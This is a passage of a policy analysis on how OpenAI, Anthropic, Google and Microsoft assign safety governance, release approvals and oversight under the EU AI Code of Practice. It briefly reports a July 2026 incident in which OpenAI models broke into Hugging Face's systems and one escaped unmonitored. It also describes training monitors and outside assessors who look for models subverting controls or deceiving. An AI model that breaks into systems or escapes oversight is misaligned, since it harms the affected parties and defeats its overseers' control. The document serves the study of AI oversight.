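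Section 6, on responsibility for risk management, takes up less than a page. OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for compliance with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, is legally responsible for compliance with the Code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". For more on release decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final decision.

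The Irish board's role is the clearest organisational change in the document. The April 2025 framework did not mention that board, and the phrase "for EU purposes" ties its new task to European law rather than California's.

The board's practical power is much less clear. OpenAI does not state who the directors are, whether they see a Model Report before a launch, or what they can do if they disagree with it. Their company places the model on the EU market, so they could presumably refuse to release it there. That would not stop OpenAI from training the model or releasing it elsewhere, and a parent company can normally replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns.

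If the Safety Advisory Group found a new model's safeguards too weak and the chief executive approved the launch anyway, the approval would stand under the Preparedness Framework unless OpenAI's main board reversed it. The Irish directors would be accountable in the EU for a model whose tests other people had run and judged. The published rules do not specify who would tell them about the disagreement, or when.

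Section 7.1 lists who may propose changes to the framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

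The section's title includes the phrase "approval process", but the text doesn't identify who approves a change. Going to a board "for oversight" could mean a vote or only a briefing. The full version at the AI Office ought to be more specific, since the Code leaves the required approvals to the company's own procedures.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to leadership. Safety staff can propose changes to the new document, but lawyers run the process. This is understandable for a document about legal duties, but it also suggests that much of the added compliance capacity is in the legal department rather than the safety function.

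Under section 7.2, OpenAI assesses the framework at least every 12 months, taking account of factors that the legal department considers, such as new laws, more capable models and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The company had already promised a yearly review of the Preparedness Framework. For the Code, it added a commitment to write and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the framework. The section names nobody responsible for looking for such failures, and OpenAI does not promise that the assessors will be independent of the teams they assess.

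The table lists the named roles, their nearest equivalents in Measure 8.1 of the Code, and how each compares with the April 2025 document.

| Role or body | Powers | Nearest role in the Code | Compared with April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or designee | Makes final release decisions and accepts remaining risk | Ownership | Unchanged |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses risks and recommends safeguards; may propose updates | Support and monitoring | Unchanged, apart from its part in the new document |
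| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions; receives material updates | Oversight | Same name, but now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversees systemic risk for EU purposes; receives material updates | Oversight | New role |
| Legal department | Runs the update process and considers what should prompt an assessment | Support and monitoring | New role |
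| Head of Preparedness, Head of Safety Systems | May propose updates | Support and monitoring, or ownership | Titles not in the earlier document, which mentions a "safety organization leader" |
| Chief Compliance Officer, General Counsel, Chief Information Security Officer | May propose updates | Unclear | Titles not in the earlier document |
| Incident response teams | Investigate and contain incidents | Ownership | The earlier document covers only security incidents |

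A title may predate the Code even if the April 2025 document does not mention it. OpenAI does not say when it made these appointments, and a company of its size would probably have had a general counsel and a head of information security even without the Code.

An agreement with US states explains the Safety and Security Committee's new position. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, traces this structure to a restructuring agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which OpenAI recorded in an October 2025 memorandum with California. The memorandum also required the Foundation to add a director who does not sit on the business's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took that seat in September 2026.

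### Gaps against the Code's four responsibilities

OpenAI's arrangements fit the Code's idea of oversight well, since two boards or their committees are responsible for it. They fit the Code's idea of risk ownership less closely. The Code's detailed arrangement assigns ownership to the executives who run research and product development, whereas OpenAI's published documents make the chief executive responsible for accepting risk and do not call anyone a risk owner.

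The detailed arrangement calls for at least one executive with no responsibility for research or products to handle support and monitoring. The Chief Compliance Officer or the General Counsel might qualify, but the only power OpenAI describes for either is to propose updates. The Safety Advisory Group does much of the risk assessment. Its members are leaders appointed by the chief executive or a designee, and some may run research or product teams.

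OpenAI matches the Code least closely on assurance. The company promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk management functions follow the framework, and outside auditors check its information security. It names no head of internal audit and no one responsible for telling either board whether the arrangements for systemic risk are adequate. On the public evidence, OpenAI has not adopted the full arrangement that would give it the presumption of compliance, though this does not automatically put it in breach.

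### OpenAI's account of the document

OpenAI (2026) said its new Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices "align with emerging legal requirements". It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to particular regulatory duties.

OpenAI's risk tiers are largely the existing levels of its Preparedness Framework, renumbered. The highest tiers for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the framework's Critical thresholds of April 2025 almost word for word, and the middle tiers follow its High thresholds closely. The public tables leave out the safeguards that the framework attaches to each level, including the rule that development must halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate protections.

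Other parts are new. In 2025, OpenAI's definition of severe harm started at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are the figures in SB 53. The promise to consider every six months whether a Model Report needs updating comes from the Code, and OpenAI cites one of the Code's appendices for an exception.

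Harmful manipulation is the most telling addition. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations. A year later, its published framework brought the subject back, listing manipulation as a systemic risk. The EU is the likely reason, since the Code names manipulation as a systemic risk and SB 53 does not. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. It sets no tiers for manipulation, although the Code asks for measurable tiers for each risk it names. So far, the Code has not led OpenAI to adopt a manipulation test that could delay a launch.

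OpenAI's account is therefore mostly accurate about how the company judges a model but incomplete about who is accountable for that judgement. The Irish board's role and the plan to correct failures under the Code are explicitly linked to EU duties, but both leave the release decision with the chief executive.

### The rewriting of the Preparedness Framework

Within three months, OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, which it had called its foundation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider set of changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

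By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also introduced automated monitoring of models during training and testing, and of Astra whenever it runs with access to tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

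The expectation that on-call teams will halt work themselves may be the largest gain in authority for OpenAI's safety function in these documents. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a release. The on-call teams share their authority with research staff and can use it only on activity that the monitoring flags, but they do not have to persuade the chief executive first.

The changes came 16 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but OpenAI attributes them to its findings about Astra and to an incident in July in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It does not mention the AI Act or the Code. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the same two causes. Constantin adds that monitoring was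 not running on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The existing framework governed decisions in the meantime. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to codify these practices.

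The Frontier Governance Framework takes its thresholds from the Preparedness Framework and relies on it for release decisions, so a substantial rewrite of the Preparedness Framework would probably require changes to both. OpenAI would then have to put material changes before the Irish board and give the AI Office the updated Frontier Governance Framework. These EU duties may make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the new rules quietly, although on this evidence the EU did not prompt the rewrite.

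### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported OpenAI as saying that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

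Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

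Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which relays reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, lists the letter's recipients as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. These are the bodies that oversee release decisions. The researchers warned that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

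An outsider cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what information was shared. A company that handles dangerous capabilities needs confidentiality rules, and safety researchers can break them. But even a justified dismissal can discourage others if they cannot tell what is allowed, and OpenAI's brief explanation does not make that clear.

Neither side refers to EU law in Chan's report, but the dispute bears on Measure 8.3 of the Code, which says that in a healthy risk culture staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk. The measure's example about retaliation fits less well, because it protects people who inform the authorities, and METR is not an authority. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for staff surveys or records of internal complaints, which would be better evidence than the public exchange. In an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*,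 Koch (2026) instead connects the dismissals to American policy, as a sign of the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

### The outside assessors of November 2026

OpenAI had used outside testers well before the Code applied. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it reported that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had worked with it on testing, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. In November 2025, it described its general approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those testers examined models, while the programme that began a year later also lets outsiders examine some of the company's internal work.

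On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors, which included giving it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

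Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Its staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

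The arrangement also strengthens the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will give the committee its full, unredacted findings and can bring disputes over access directly to the committee. The committee can already demand information from leadership under the Preparedness Framework, and it will now also hear from people who do not work for the chief executive.

Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors cannot have a substantive conversation with staff OpenAI has not approved in advance unless the company is involved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards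 yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restriction on conversations matters more because it came weeks after a dispute over contact with METR.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation in some circumstances, so the assessors' findings could be useful in a Model Report. But OpenAI gave a different reason for the programme, presenting it as fulfilling the company's commitments under the White House Accord, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the announcement left out Altman's stronger promise and that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act.

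OpenAI and five other companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes its focus as independent audits and internal controls. In December the signatories agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

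Those steps resemble the Code's monitoring, assurance and oversight roles. Appointing a safety auditor this winter would fill the largest gap in OpenAI's published arrangements under the Code, but the White House deadline would be a more obvious reason for the appointment than the Code.

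## Anthropic, a full signatory

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed all three chapters of the Code. Its written safety policy dates from 2023 and gave a named officer a role in approving releases. In February 2026, seven months after announcing that it would sign, Anthropic withdrew the policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It remained a signatory, so its case helps distinguish the commitments a company can withdraw from those that still bind it under the Code.

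### The July 2025 statement

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code (PPC Land, 2025). It attached no condition, whereas OpenAI had made its signature depend on the AI Board's approval of the text. In its statement, Anthropic wrote that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, and that the company had long championed these values.

In explaining why it signed, Anthropic also argued that flexible safety standards would help Europe realise the economic gains from AI, citing an analysis that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. It wanted the Code to change with the technology, because developers are still working out how to assess the risks the Code names. It expected bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to establish common practices. Developers who help establish them would also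 shape the Code's standard of "best practice", because that standard depends on what providers accept.

Anthropic also wrote that the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". This is the selection reading, and it flatters Anthropic much as OpenAI's version flattered OpenAI. It has some outside support. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's statement mentioned no new role, committee or sign-off.

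To illustrate useful flexibility, Anthropic cited a recent update that clarified which attackers its stronger security standard had to withstand. The update, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders, rather than only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under the Code, Anthropic would have to explain a similar change to the AI Office.

### Who approved releases before the Code

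Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, almost two years before the Code. The policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic has to protect it more heavily against misuse and theft. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

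Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force when the Commission published the Code. It required staff to test a model and argue in a Capability Report that the model was safely below the danger thresholds. If they could not show this, the company had to add stronger protections and describe them in a Safeguards Report. Both reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made "the ultimate determination" and settled any questions about release.

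If the two decided to proceed, they first had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust, a body outside the company's management, to protect its public mission. A particular release did not need approval from the board or the Trust, but changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after it consulted the Trust.

On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's chief executive could release a model against the group's advice, but approving releases was one of the officer's listed duties at Anthropic, so a refusal should have stopped a launch. But Anthropic's policy had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule on who could appoint or remove the officer. A chief executive with the power to replace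 the officer could have bypassed a refusal.

The officer also reviewed major contracts, checked that the safety work had enough resources, and received reports of policy violations, which staff could make anonymously. Anthropic promised to protect these staff from retaliation and to set up a way to bring complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

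These rules date from October 2024 at the latest, because the two updates in spring 2025 changed only the capability thresholds and the scope of the security standard. In October 2024 the AI Act was already law, but it lists no such posts or approvals, and the Code's drafters were only starting work. EU requirements therefore cannot plausibly explain Anthropic's officer, its release approvals or its internal reporting channel.

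Anthropic had also begun to check whether it was following its own rules. In October 2024 it published a review of its first year under the policy, which is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026). One set of evaluations had finished three days late. Some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and removed the fixed buffer.

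The Code's yearly Framework assessment calls for a similar exercise, so Anthropic was able to do this part of the work before 2025. However, it judged its own failures and relaxed two of the rules it had not met.

### The document that Anthropic uses for the Code

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not its main compliance document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

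Anthropic wrote that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The announcement named no other law. Blockchain News, a less authoritative source, reports that Anthropic also uses the framework to address the EU's rules. The framework is therefore probably the public counterpart of the one that the Code requires. The AI Office is entitled to an unredacted version, which may be longer or contain material written only for the EU.

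Anthropic seems to have designed the public document mainly for California. It announced the framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, in a post that is almost entirely about that law and the case for a similar federal one. As Anthropic described it, the framework covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by AI and loss of control over it. That description omits harmful manipulation, the fourth risk named in the Code. OpenAI's public framework at least lists manipulation as a systemic risk and names the Irish company responsible for compliance in the EU.

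It is also unclear which document Anthropic relied on between August 2025, when the Act's duties began, and December. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), published in November, compares company policies with the Code and uses version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy for Anthropic. The company may have given the AI Office that policy or an early draft of the compliance framework. It may also have given the Office nothing yet, since the Office had promised signatories some patience.

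Some of the compliance framework's content was new, including its tiers for hacking. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for hacking. The Code calls for such tiers, but SB 53 also covers cyberattacks, so the addition cannot be credited to the EU alone. Anthropic described much of the framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

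### Anthropic's roles and the Code's four responsibilities

| Arrangement | In place by | Nearest part of Commitment 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | September 2023 | Ownership; support and monitoring |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | September 2023 | Oversight |
| Release approval by the chief executive and the officer | October 2024 | Ownership |
| Board approval of policy changes | October 2024 | Oversight |
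| Anonymous internal reporting | October 2024 | Risk culture |
| Commitment to a yearly outside review of procedures | October 2024 | Assurance |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | None directly |
| Wider reporting channels and a new anti-retaliation policy | February 2026 | Risk culture |
| Trust's power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | April 2026 | Oversight; assurance |

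Anthropic's oversight arrangements match the Code reasonably well. The board receives the risk assessments and approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Trust could count as the separate independent body that the Code allows. The policy does not assign oversight to a particular board committee.

Anthropic fits the Code less well on separating ownership from monitoring. Its Responsible Scaling Officer helps write the policy, oversees its implementation, interprets it, approves releases under it and hears complaints that someone has broken it. The Code's detailed arrangement gives monitoring to an executive with no responsibility for research or products. According to AI Productivity, the officer appointed in the 2024 update was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer at the time. An executive who leads research would not meet the Code's test.

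This combination has a safety advantage because a senior co-founder understands the tests and can refuse a launch with less fear for his position than a compliance manager could. But he would also be judging his own colleagues' work, which the Code's separation of roles is meant to prevent.

For assurance, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, but the policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that the right people approved a report without considering whether the report was any good. The Code's assurance role is broader because it requires a view on whether the arrangements are adequate. The policy also does not provide for a head of internal audit or an equivalent role. Anthropic's approach to assurance is still closer to the Code than anything OpenAI had published by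 May 2026.

Three of the arrangements in the table came after the Code, and Anthropic has explained two of them without mentioning the EU. It wrote that the new anti-retaliation policy, which also lets staff inquire informally about possible violations, aligns with the revised Responsible Scaling Policy. It introduced the Trust's new powers as another revision of that policy. SB 53 also includes whistleblower protections, which give the company another reason to improve its reporting channels.

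### The February 2026 change

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a complete rewrite. Under the old policy, if a model needed the stronger security standard and Anthropic could not yet provide it, the company had to find equivalent temporary measures. If that failed, it had to delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until it met the standard. These rules applied whatever other companies did, with one exception in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

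Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations involving highly capable models, meaning roughly those that could greatly accelerate AI research:

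- Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor; or
- all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

The company called this a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

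Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the argument for giving up the promise depends on a prediction. Its supporters could reply that a company should settle such rules before it is under pressure to break them. But a pause commitment is meant to bind the company when stopping is expensive, and strong competition is the most likely reason it would be.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely concluded it had broken its commitments. Some argued that no AI company's safety promises should count for anything. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to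 make its models safer even where it has not promised to do so. This describes an intention, and Anthropic could still decide against a pause.

The rewrite also changed the approval process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now approve Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. The old policy required them to inform the board and the Trust before proceeding, but they now do so promptly after approving a report. However, both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models already create similar risks. The rewrite also made outside review compulsory for reports on highly capable models if the public version omits important information.

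### What Anthropic still owes under Measure 4.2

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without asking a regulator. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a change does not affect Anthropic's commitment under Measure 4.2 of the Code not to proceed with a model while its systemic risks are unacceptable.

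Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic trains a model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, and a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak protections. Anthropic's chief executive might argue that a second such model would add little to the danger. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, that argument could succeed if the board and the Trust agreed. Anthropic would then have to publish its reasoning, including a comparison with its competitors.

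Measure 4.2 concerns the risks of the signatory's own model. The rival's carelessness would not make Anthropic's model any less dangerous, so Anthropic would need another reason to call the risk acceptable. However, the Code lets each signatory write its own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic could try to include a comparison with rivals, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that was compatible with the Act. Under its policy, Anthropic also considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which raises the same difficulty.

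The remaining duty is real but less precise than the one Anthropic withdrew. The old policy specified the protections a model needed and required the company to stop if those protections were not in place. Measure 4.2 can also require a company to stop, but only after the company judges the risk unacceptable by its own standards. However, the Commission can now question that judgement and fine the company if it has broken the Act.

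A signatory must also carry out the processes in its Framework. If Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its Framework, the Code would have covered its promise to pause, and Anthropic could have removed the promise only by explaining the change to the AI Office. But Anthropic had moved its legal duties into a separate document two months earlier, so it could rewrite the voluntary policy without necessarily changing the legal one. Nothing suggests that it separated them for this purpose, and the February change was public and fully explained. Because the documents are separate, though, the officer's power to approve releases may be enforceable under the Code only if the compliance framework includes it.

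The Code now also requires more frequent justification than Anthropic's voluntary policy. It requires a Model Report for every new model with systemic risk. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, and between reports it promises only to discuss how a significantly more capable model changes its analysis. If Anthropic left the Code, it would no longer have to produce Model Reports, but Article 55 would still require it to assess and reduce systemic risks.

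### The securities filing of October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement for its planned initial public offering. A company can be liable under American securities law for misleading statements in such a filing, so its wording deserves more weight than a blog post's. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning about "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI.

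Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A company that expects regulators to single it out has a reason to invest in lawyers and good records wherever it operates. Some of Anthropic's compliance capacity may therefore be a response to political risk in general rather than to the AI Act.

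*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing, and none is about EU compliance. Mowshowitz chose them according to his own interests, so this is only weak evidence that the AI Act is a minor matter for the company. Several of the points bear on who can hold Anthropic to its safety rules. The founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, and together with employees they can overrule the Trust. The Trust would take control only after enough founders had left, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles a general governance body more than one for AI safety.

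This weakens the Trust as an independent overseer under the Code. It can ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers, but it depends on founders who could overrule it, some of whom may also be responsible for the research under review. Law360 reports a warning that ordinary voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. That could protect a cautious board from investors who want faster releases, but it would make a reckless board equally hard to replace.

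Mowshowitz also reads the filing as confirming the February change, under which Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. He describes the company's main business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. In his view, the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

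## Google, Microsoft and Amazon, large companies with existing compliance departments

Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three chapters of the Code. They had dealt with European regulators for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic, and by July 2025 they employed staff to handle EU laws on privacy, competition and online platforms. They could therefore assign the Code's duties to those staff, to the people who test their AI models, or to both.

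### The signing statements

Google announced on 30 July 2025, three days before the AI Act's duties began, that it would sign the Code. Kroet attributed the announcement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, to Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Walker wrote that the final Code was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version, but that the Code and the AI Act could still slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

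These objections concern the burden of complying, and none suggests that Google lacked the means to comply. Google signed anyway, and MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google would not opt out of any measure. OpenAI and Anthropic had both described the Code as building on their own safety work. Google did not, and its post does not mention its safety staff or framework.

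Eight days after the Commission published the Code, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had not committed to signing it. "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents," he said on 18 July, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He added that Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive. Two weeks later the company was on the first list of signatories. The quick decision suggests that Microsoft expected to reorganise little, although the AI Office's promise of patience would also have made signing easier. Amazon was on the same list but seems to have published no explanation.

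The safety chapter applied most clearly to Google. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model the chapter covers. Their other examples were OpenAI and Anthropic models. It is less clear how much of the chapter applied to Microsoft's and Amazon's own models in 2025.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025 and version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Only versions 3.0 and 3.1 could have been written in response to the finished Code.

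Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said version 3.0 expanded the risks that Google DeepMind tracks. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026). Google made this change about ten weeks after the Code was published, and it may show EU influence, as may OpenAI's later addition. Google still calls the threshold exploratory.

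Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections, and adds lower levels for significant but not severe harm. Staff test a model against these levels. If it reaches one, they develop protections and assess the remaining risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google can release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

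The framework does not identify that function. Version 3.1 added a three-sentence section on governance, which describes a "well-established" structure with responsibilities at every level of the organisation, including "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the section thin because it does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind and four other developers published fuller frameworks as EU and American deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked clear decision authority.

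Google has named some of its review bodies elsewhere. The AI Track lists the Google DeepMind Launch Review and the AGI Futures Council among the company's governance forums. Either could be the unnamed function, but the framework does not connect either body to that function.

Version 3.1 never mentions the Code or the AI Act, but parts of it resemble the Code. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". This closely matches the Code's rule on Framework assessments. The sentence about responsibilities at every level resembles Measure 8.1. The Code probably influenced the wording, but Google calls its structure well-established, so it is not claiming to have built a new one.

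Google's framework is narrower than the Code in one respect. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google requires a judgement on the remaining risk only before external release, not for internal use or further development. Measure 4.2 of the Code covers development and use as well as sale. The AI Office receives an unredacted version of the framework, which may include additional procedures.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance document. The GovAI analysis is tentatively positive about this. If the version the AI Office has is essentially the same as Google's voluntary policy, Google would have to explain to the regulator if it weakened that policy. Anthropic avoided having to do this when it rewrote its own voluntary policy.

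### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The framework began with voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other developers made in May 2024, with the support of several governments. But the revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the only one of the three companies' frameworks that mentions the Code by name. In its change log, Microsoft describes the revision as an update "following finalization" of the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on advanced AI.

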